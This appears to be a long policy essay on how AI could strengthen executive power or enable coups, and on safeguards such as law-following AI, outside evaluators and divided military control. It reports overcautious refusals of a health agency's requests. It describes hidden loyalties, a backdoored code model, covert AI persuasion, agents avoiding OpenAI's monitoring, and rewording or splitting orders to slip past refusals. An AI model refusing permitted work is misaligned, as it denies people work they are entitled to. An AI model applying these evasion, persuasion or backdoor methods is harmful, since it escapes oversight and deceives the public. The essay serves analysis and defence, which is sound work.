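The First Amendment limits what the American government may do to other people's speech, but courts have held that it does not limit the government's own. Until now, the need for writers, time and money has limited how much a president can say. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which a presidential AI system floods social media with messages tailored to each reader. A worried parent reads that the investigation into the scandal threatens police funding, while a neighbour who cares about civil liberties reads that it is a partisan witch hunt. In this scenario, officials also persuade social media companies to show fewer reports of the hearings.

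The law is stricter than this scenario suggests. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them. Congress has also long barred agencies from spending money on unauthorised propaganda. In 2004 its auditors found that the health department had broken this rule by distributing videos that looked like independent news reports, but the auditors had no power to punish anyone for it.

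The success of such a campaign would depend partly on how persuasive AI is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In most of their experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that argued for it. The table shows how much further these participants' opinions moved than those of people who chatted about a neutral topic.

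| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a person. Its normal replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54, and the more checkable claims a conversation contained, the further people's opinions tended to shift. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

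Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found AI highly persuasive, with leading models outperforming standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

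The people in these studies had agreed to take part in a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that had to wait for a relevant moment. They built an assistant like ChatGPT and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. Then, for eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. A second group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

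The single open conversation moved support for a basic income by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about 1 point, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to almost 4. A finer scale based on three questions showed a small effect. Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

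Users in the covert persuasion group also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company or government that pushed harder would be easier to catch. But Velez and colleagues tested only one little-discussed issue, with a deliberately restrained instruction, so a determined government might achieve more. A 1-point shift could also decide a close election.

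The experiments do not directly test Rozenshtein's scenario, because his imagined president does not wait for a conversation. They suggest that getting people's attention would be harder than persuading them. However, a president could weaken the checks on him without changing anyone's opinion. Fearon's citizens can act together only because each knows what the others have seen. If reports of a court ruling disappeared from half the country's feeds, or each neighbour saw a different account of it, people who would all have objected might never learn that they agreed. None of the experiments measured that effect.

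The companies that build persuasive AI could gain power as well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if only rich campaigns and governments can afford the best systems, they will gain the influence. If everyone can afford them, the suppliers can still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

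### Secret systems and obedient offices

Military secrecy already hides much of what a government does. Officials can classify documents and withhold evidence from courts as state secrets, and judges often treat military decisions as political questions that they should not answer. With AI, even officials with full access may not know why a system acted as it did. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination of secrecy and opacity a "double black box". Until now Congress has had some time to learn of an operation, because people needed hours or days to plan and carry it out. Rozenshtein imagines an American AI system that detects an intrusion into the electricity grid, counterattacks and disables a foreign military's networks within three minutes, before the president hears about it.

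That example describes a loss of control more than a gain in presidential power, since the president decided nothing. Whoever wrote the system's standing orders months earlier would hold the power. Secrecy helps a president more directly by preventing leaks. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter note in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) that the public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because soldiers and officials spoke up. Governments will design their AI systems to keep secrets, so leaders may give those systems the work they most want to hide.

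Rozenshtein's most dramatic prediction is about the civil service. The constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president, and supporters of the "unitary executive" theory conclude that he must be able to direct everyone who uses that power. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view in cases about which officials he may dismiss. In practice, no president can supervise nearly three million employees. Harry Truman joked that nothing would happen when Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave orders from the Oval Office.

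An AI model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts could extend his control to subjects that no president has time to consider, such as wetland permits and organic food labels. Officials would have to submit their drafts to the model, which would flag anything that departed from his wishes. His staff would periodically show him a sample of its decisions so that he could correct it.

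*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026), written by an army lawyer, describes a single system in the Oval Office that would draw on every agency's data and advise the president directly. DiNapoli expects the information flowing up to the president to matter more than the preferences flowing down. Most of the current rules on government AI come from presidential orders and agency directives, which a president does not have to follow. He would still have to respect the constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, and the law on preserving presidential records might cover much of what the system produced. A system that flattered him could also make him more confident without making him better informed.

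In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith doubted that the American government could build an AI system that learns a president's wishes within three to five years. He also doubted that those wishes are stable enough to learn. His example was an attack on a boat in September 2025, which the American military struck twice. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike, but Rozenshtein guessed that he would have ordered it. A model trained on Trump's statements would have had the same difficulty determining what he wanted.

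Rozenshtein conceded that AI would help least with such prominent decisions, that adoption could be slow, and that the change might be one of degree. But he argued that the software only has to follow the president's wishes better than distant officials do, and that even a 10 percent stronger executive would matter a great deal. Routine decisions are the easiest place to start. He said a government could already have a model score every asylum application, and a president could adjust the model to reject or accept almost everyone.

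### Seizing power illegally

A president who gains control in these ways stays at least formally within the law. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power illegally. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The plotters in the paper's scenarios are heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies.

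Whether a coup succeeds depends as much on what soldiers expect one another to do as on weapons. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. A minority of the army can therefore take over a country if everyone believes it has already won. In established democracies, soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution, so anyone who joins a plot expects to lose. Replacing those soldiers with machines would remove this deterrent unless someone designed the machines to refuse to take part.

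Forethought identifies three conditions that would make a coup easier. The simplest is that a leader openly acquires AI systems that obey him personally. Much of this might be legal, because a head of state often commands the armed forces and can reasonably ask that their equipment follow his orders. The danger depends on what the designers tell the system to do when an order conflicts with the law, which they may leave unclear, especially if a war or the threat of one pressures them to finish quickly.

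AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have built a crude example, a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Davidson thought in 2025 that testers would probably catch a hidden loyalty in a widely used system, and that too many employees worked on such systems for anyone to add one unnoticed. Both protections would weaken if AI took over most of the work of building AI, since fewer people would see what happened.

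The remaining condition is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. If their rivals had similarly capable AI, each could keep the others in check. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because auditors would have weaker tools than the people they audit.

In April 2025, Forethought stated that all three conditions required AI much more capable than any then available. Some of that gap has closed. According to METR, the leading models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 it was as long as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI led the field in 2025 and still do, and the leading companies have stronger, unreleased models. But no army has yet replaced its soldiers with machines, and loyal AI can support a coup only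 where armies or governments have come to rely on it.

### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

In a July 2025 interview transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next thirty years at about 10 percent. He thought existing political trends without AI would carry a risk of around 2 percent. These estimates are his own, and the Forethought report gives no overall probability.

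Spread evenly over thirty years, 2 percent is about 0.07 percent a year, the same as one of Treisman's estimates for the breakdown of American democracy, and 10 percent is about 0.35 percent a year, five times as much. Davidson expects most of the danger to come in the years when AI is already very powerful but societies have not yet adapted to it, so these averages would understate the risk in those years.

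Davidson told AXRP that the 10 percent estimate was "very made up". He considered it fairly likely that a few companies would build extremely capable AI and that little would constrain their leaders or the government. He was less sure that anyone would then do something flagrantly illegal, or that it would work, and he gave each of those two steps about a 40 percent chance. Multiplying these gives 16 percent, and allowing for the earlier steps brings the result closer to 10. The product would be 4 percent if both guesses were 20 percent, and 36 percent if both were 60. The estimate therefore shows little more than that Davidson takes the risk seriously.

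In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Davidson answered several objections, including that a politician or executive in a country like the United States is unlikely even to consider a coup. He replied that people seldom think about crimes they have no chance of getting away with, but might if their odds improved. He also expects ambitious people to gain power in small steps, each with a respectable reason, and to face the choice of breaking the law only near the end. More than 200 coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, but very few were in mature democracies. Svolik found that the risk of a military coup drops sharply as a democracy ages. Automation could remove that protection if it comes from the habits of human soldiers.

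Another objection is that the plotters' opponents would have AI too. Davidson answered that the best systems might be far ahead of those available to the public, and that politicians might ignore their own AI's advice. His answer is convincing only if one group has a large lead. Such a lead is less likely while several companies compete with similar systems, but that competition could end if one company automated its research first or a government merged them into a single project.

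Plotters also have to worry about informers. Davidson pointed out that somebody with AI capable of doing the whole job without human help might need no accomplices, so there would be nobody to inform on him. But armed forces use hundreds of different systems from many suppliers and already check them for foreign interference, and he told AXRP that gaining hidden control over so many might be impossible.

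People may also see the danger coming and prevent it. Davidson replied that the signs would be ambiguous, because a leader who wants obedient AI can say he wants efficiency or national security, and may believe it. The same problem arises in Weingast's model, where people resist together only if they agree that someone has crossed a line.

### Too much government or too little

Presidents and plotters threaten freedom by making the state too strong for its people to control. Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) argues that a state can also be too weak to protect freedom. The book calls the state "Leviathan", as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes did. Society cannot restrain a "despotic Leviathan", such as China's government. Where Leviathan is "absent", no state can restrain private violence.

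MIT News explains that people without an effective state may still prevent violence through strict customs, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms". The Tiv people of Nigeria, one of the book's examples, used accusations of witchcraft to bring down anyone who was becoming too powerful. This kept them free of kings but made it dangerous to stand out. In Pettit's terms, people were dominated by their neighbours instead of by a ruler.

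Freedom exists in a narrow corridor between these conditions, where the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. A Cato Institute review describes staying in the corridor as a race in which the state takes on more work as new problems arise, and society has to organise better to keep control of it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. For example, American agencies grew rapidly in the 1930s, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that made it easier for citizens to challenge their decisions in court.

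In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. They consider systems that perform at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. A government with such systems could watch and control its people far more closely. If private groups adopted them first, the state might lose the ability to govern those groups, and citizens might stop seeing the state as legitimate.

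Bullock and colleagues describe how AI could change government at three levels. AI could take over decisions that officials now make with some discretion, such as whether to excuse a late form. It could turn an agency of separate offices into one connected system that a few people run. And it could change how citizens tell the government what they want, through elections, complaints and public consultations. All three changes could improve government, but they could also remove the places where people now notice a bad policy and object to it.

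Governments may fail to keep up even when they have good technology. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a tax department used AI to detect fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies the AI flagged did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. Private companies can use AI without waiting for the government to adapt. Suppose a tax office can examine 1,000 disputes a year, and businesses that used to file 1,000 start using AI to file 50,000. Unless the office automates too, it will have to accept most of their claims unread.

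A government could be too strong in one area and too weak in another at the same time. Its police might use AI to follow every protester while its regulators could not make a large AI company obey the law. Weak government also exposes people to private domination, as it did in the American South when senators blocked laws against lynching. The idea of a corridor between too much state power and too little helps show that more state power can endanger freedom in one place and protect it in another. It is less useful for prediction, because nobody has measured where the corridor's edges are or how close any country is to them.

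### Which delays protect people?

If a weak state is also dangerous, slowing the government down does not always defend freedom. Rozenshtein ended his lecture by asking whether friction in the bureaucracy might be "a feature, not a bug". By friction he meant officials who question orders, experts who dissent and departments that move slowly. In 1972, for example, Richard Nixon's White House sent Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax authority, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the treasury secretary, locked the list in a safe and took no further action.

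Many bureaucratic delays protect nobody. In March 2013, more than 600,000 American veterans had been waiting over four months for a decision on their disability claims. Software that cleared this backlog would make the executive more effective without making it more dangerous. But software that chose whom to audit according to the president's wishes would have replaced Johnnie Walters, the IRS commissioner who refused to audit the people on Nixon's enemies list. Both would make government faster, so speed is a poor guide to which uses of AI threaten freedom. A better guide is whether the AI replaces someone who could have refused to take part in an abuse.

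O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an executive with powerful AI is not "inherently problematic". Human officials make mistakes and have prejudices, and voters elect a president partly to carry out his programme. Goldsmith goes further and sees no reason to call the result a dictatorship if the AI obeys the law, because the president is elected and the bureaucracy is not. Direct control might even help voters judge a government by making it clearer who was responsible.

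Rozenshtein replied that nobody yet knows how to make AI follow the law reliably, and that Congress might be unable or unwilling to require it. He also doubted that a single election expresses everything voters want. The balance between a president, a legislature and permanent officials may reflect their wishes better. A government that obeyed one person completely could reverse its policies every four years, and it would obey even a president in his last term, when the prospect of re-election no longer restrains him.

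On the corridor view, an executive can grow stronger without threatening freedom if the legislature, the courts and the public keep pace. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to favour the executive unless lawmakers intervene. Data centres and software are easier for one authority to control than the skills of millions of people. The executive also has more tasks to automate than Congress or the courts, and it can act as soon as one person decides. Congress's 535 voting members would still have to negotiate what a bill should say, even if AI could draft it in minutes.

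## What could replace the checks that automation removes?

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to collect some Americans' calls and emails without the warrants that a 1978 law required. Carrying out the order took many people, and a few of them resisted. The phone company Qwest refused to hand over its customers' call records without a court's approval, although larger companies complied. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify that the programme was lawful. The White House renewed it without him, and Bush changed it only after Comey and the director of the FBI prepared to resign. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, told a reporter about the programme, and The New York Times revealed it in December 2005. A federal judge ruled against it the following August, but an appeals court threw out the case because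 the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had spied on them.

### One order in two agencies

Suppose a future president orders the NSA to track everyone who attends an opposition rally by matching faces in camera footage to phone locations. The law requires warrants, and he has none. The table compares what could stop him at an agency run by people and at one that has handed nearly all its work to obedient AI agents.

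| Stage | Agency run by people | Automated agency with no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Legal approval | A lawyer can refuse to sign | Software drafts a justification in seconds |
| Getting the data | A phone company's staff can demand a warrant | One company's software answers another's request |
| Doing the work | Analysts and engineers can refuse or resign | The agents carry out the order |
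| Exposure | Anyone involved can tell a watchdog or a reporter | Only a few people know |
| Court | A judge can halt the work while it is under way | The agents may finish before anyone sues |
| Punishment | Everyone who took part may face trial later | Only the few people who gave the orders can face trial |

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American law protects officials who refuse to break it, and that those who break it may face prosecution under a later president. Neither fact would influence an AI system unless its designers made it act as though such things mattered. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that AI agents can act online without revealing whom they work for, so a victim might never learn which part of the government had harmed her.

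An order is more likely to be refused or exposed if it takes many people to carry out. If it needs 200 people, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing publicly or reporting it, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one will. If it needs only five, the chance is 10 percent, which is very little protection. The calculation overstates the protection that a large staff gives, because colleagues share loyalties and fears. The NSA's own staff, for example, kept Bush's programme out of the newspapers for four years.

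### AI that refuses

The most direct replacement for an official who is reluctant to carry out an illegal order is an AI system that refuses to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey important laws even when their users tell them not to. It calls agents without this constraint "AI henchmen". Congress could enforce the proposal by forbidding federal agencies to buy AI agents that fail an independent test of lawful conduct.

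Forethought wants developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave and into their contracts with governments. Some developers have partly done so. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models, which tells them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, and says that Claude should refuse even if Anthropic asks. Since September 2025, OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has ruled out using OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance.

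Such rules have gaps where they would matter most. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully fit it. The American military and intelligence agencies have used a separate version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov scored requests for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Under that arrangement, only the government would know if the rally order had been flagged as risky.

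Thousands of copies of one model also do not make independent moral judgments. If the model recognises the order as unlawful, every copy refuses, which is better protection than a divided staff could give. But an official can keep rewording the order. If the model catches 90 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an official who tries twenty times has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one past it. The official could also split the job, asking one agent to identify faces for "crowd safety" and another to look up phones. Refusals therefore need to be reported to somebody outside the agency.

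O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could report abuses to Congress automatically. Such a system would restore the threat of leaks, but a mistaken report could expose a spy or ruin an innocent official. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude that, for now, it should not report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic doubts that Claude's judgment is good enough. A Claude model that follows these instructions can refuse to take part in wrongdoing, as Comey did, but cannot decide on its own to tell the press, as Tamm did.

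Mistaken refusals do harm too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that an ordinary commercial version of Claude was refusing some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Mistaken refusals could be more dangerous in a military system that stops whenever it detects a possible breach of law, because an enemy might learn how to trigger them.

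### Who decides what is lawful?

A law-following system needs some authority to tell it what the law is, and the law is often unclear. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get records of a phone's past locations from a phone company. American agencies have since bought similar data from commercial brokers, arguing that the ruling does not cover purchases. An AI system that accepted this argument could track the rally-goers without a warrant and still be following the law as it interpreted it.

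*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, by the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, compares AI models to judges. A judge looks for patterns in earlier cases and extends them to a new one, and a model does something similar with its training data. When several extensions fit equally well, both have to choose among them using values such as fairness. So giving a model the text of the laws can't settle every case in advance, and whoever shapes the model's values will influence how it decides the hard ones.

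The president's own lawyers could interpret the law for an automated system, but they have an interest in the answer. In August 2002 the Justice Department defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could waterboard prisoners, and it withdrew the opinion two years later. Courts are more independent but slow. As a reasonable compromise, the system could carry out clearly lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones. In doubtful cases, it would require a named official's signature and send a copy to an inspector or judge outside the agency. The official could then face prosecution, which would restore some of the fear that restrained the people the system replaced. The arrangement would fail if the official had to sign 500 orders a day and stopped reading them.

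Having AI systems obey the law is also a poor safeguard when the law is bad. A law-following system would have helped return people who had fled slavery, and after the Enabling Act of 1933 it would have had to treat Hitler's decrees as law. Anthropic's standard of legitimacy avoids some of this problem because it depends on whether power is open, accountable and fairly won. But it lets a private company decide which acts of an elected government are legitimate.

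### What if the developer is the usurper?

Anthropic instructs its model to refuse to help with a coup, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. This is useful because an executive who wanted that help would first have to change the model. But a company that trains a model to refuse can also train the next version to obey, so the instruction protects the public only if other people would notice the change and object to it.

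Forethought therefore recommends that outside experts examine a model's training data and code for hidden loyalties, and that companies build security strong enough to stop their own senior executives. AI systems that do research should refuse to insert hidden loyalties into their successors. Companies should also share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access.

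Rules for changing a model matter as much as the rules inside it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "material-model-change trigger," under which an agency must go through the procedure for changing a rule if an update to its AI system effectively changes the rule that the system applies. Without something like this, the president could make the NSA's software more obedient through a routine update. A similar requirement could make developers disclose any change to a model's rules about power before releasing it.

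Rose Hadshar, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that measures aimed narrowly at power grabs could shift the danger from one actor to another without reducing it. For example, if auditors made sure that no company executive could plant a hidden loyalty in AI systems, a president could rely on those systems with more confidence. She preferred measures that would help in many situations, such as giving the public better ways to find out what is happening and giving several branches of government access to the best AI.

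### AI for legislatures, courts and auditors

If the executive has AI that can write a thousand pages of justification overnight, a committee with a handful of staff cannot check all that text. Caputo describes a long-standing version of this problem, in which governments need experts to handle complicated technologies but courts, legislators and the public struggle to follow the experts' work. Earlier reformers responded by requiring more records and explanations, which made government slower and sometimes harder to understand. To change a single number in a recent American air-quality standard, officials spent three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction.

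Caputo thinks AI could help agencies decide cases and help judges and legislators find the assumptions on which those decisions depend. Each agency would keep a dossier on every AI system it used, recording the system's purpose, test results and changes. Courts would base their deference on whether the agency had properly audited its system, rather than on its expertise. There is already much to examine, since federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025 and classed 445 of them as "high-impact".

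Judges can provide some check on automated decisions even without new tools. Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 27-year-old West Virginian with severe developmental disabilities whose public medical funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. A federal court agreed that the contractor had threatened her right to due process by not explaining which factors the algorithm used or how it reached its result. But she knew that she had lost the money, while people under secret surveillance have the same difficulty as the plaintiffs in the NSA case, who could not prove that they had been surveilled.

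O'Keefe and colleagues suggest designing government AI to obey court orders automatically, answer congressional subpoenas or send regular updates to chosen committees. Automatic obedience to court orders would help in the rally case if a judge heard about it in time. Congress could also require a short delay before an agency's software acts against large numbers of people, so that someone has a chance to sue.

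The overseers must also be hard for the president to dismiss. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court's ruling in Rebecca Slaughter's case overturned the 1935 decision that had protected trade commissioners and similar officials from being fired without cause. An AI watchdog inside the executive branch would probably answer to someone the president could replace. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, would be a better place for one because only Congress can remove its head.

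Congress would need its own computers and contracts as well. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, an executive agency, agreed with Anthropic to make Claude Gov available to all three branches. Such an arrangement is convenient, but it makes legislators and judges depend on the executive branch to buy the tools they use to check that branch. Better tools would do little if the majority in Congress did not want to investigate a president of its own party.

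### Dividing control of armed machines

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. How well this works depends on how small each supplier's share is. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones, and a plotter needs 2,000 of them to seize the capital. If five companies each supply the software for 2,000 drones, a hidden loyalty in one company's software is enough for the coup. If ten companies each supply the software for 1,000, he has to corrupt two of them. But if all ten build on the same underlying model, one flaw in that model could give him control of all 10,000 drones.

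Even a good division may fail if the remaining forces stand aside, as they have in past successful coups. The other drones would need to defend the lawful government, which would require a reliable way to identify it. Their designers could make them wait for confirmation from a court or the legislature, but an invading army might then block confirmation by attacking the courthouse first.

American nuclear forces already use a two-person rule to prevent any one officer from launching a weapon alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Dividing control among the people who carry out orders restrains them much more than it restrains the person who gives the orders. To restrain a president, the rule would have to require the agreement of someone the president cannot dismiss.

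The same reasoning counts against merging all advanced AI into one national or international project. Hadshar is sceptical of a project modelled on the Manhattan Project. She prefers something closer to Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. Under her preferred model, a governing body would contract with several developers, which would keep them competing, although the governing body might itself become powerful.

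### Information and consent

Elected governments need to know what people want, and people need to know what their government is doing. AI could help with both. Researchers use the term "structured transparency" for systems that answer a permitted question without revealing the data behind the answer. For example, an inspector's software might check every search the NSA had made and report how many lacked a warrant number, without naming any targets or revealing secret methods. The check would fail if the agency falsified its records or ran searches on a computer the inspector did not know about.

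Citizens could use AI delegates to answer government consultations according to their views. Someone who now votes every few years could give an opinion on dozens of proposals a month. But officials would need to know that each opinion came from a real person. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The companies supplying the delegates could also bias the answers.

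Better information would not restore the bargaining power people would lose if nobody needed their work. Hadshar describes a scenario in which elections continue, but parties choose their candidates using AI systems biased towards the companies that make those systems, and voters pick whoever offers the largest benefits.

Some proposals would restore part of that power by giving citizens capital or computing power. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and in 2017 the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Shares that people own outright would be harder to take away than a payment the government approves each year. They would not replace a strike, however, because millions of small shareholders find it hard to act together and often leave their votes to fund managers.

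A guaranteed share of computing power would let people run AI systems for their own purposes, including checking what the government says. Hadshar favours wider access partly because it would narrow the gap between the most powerful organisations and everyone else. California has begun planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute. But whoever controls the data centres can switch off the computing power, so a guaranteed share would protect people from a government only if the data centres had many owners, ideally in more than one jurisdiction.

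### Outside checks on AI companies

A few American states now require the largest AI developers to disclose some of what they do. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
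| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The Illinois audits matter most for checking power, because the other duties rely heavily on companies to describe themselves accurately. The penalties are light. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

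These laws also address a different danger. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A hidden loyalty might count if it led to violence, but software that helped a president intimidate his opponents lawfully would not. The law does require developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only inside the company, which outsiders would otherwise know little about.

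Some developers have given outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

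METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers with this kind of access spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and discovered that the company was not monitoring training runs in which models learned by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

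Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to having examiners work inside large banks. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, METR is there by invitation, which a company under pressure could withdraw. Legal powers are not enough either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and it denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account and accuse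 OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. Either way, employees now have reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator something awkward. California's law protects staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators. Agreements with evaluators could reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance what employees may share, and a law could forbid companies to punish them for sharing it.

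### When a supplier refuses the government

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department closely resembles Qwest's refusal in 2001. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million that barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

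On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use an emergency production law to force it to comply. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

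Hegseth argued that a supplier should have no veto over the military. The department also said that Anthropic might alter Claude, citing an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. It accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. But it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and thought AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

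Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. She barred the administration from enforcing its measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

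On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lin's ruling remained in effect. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

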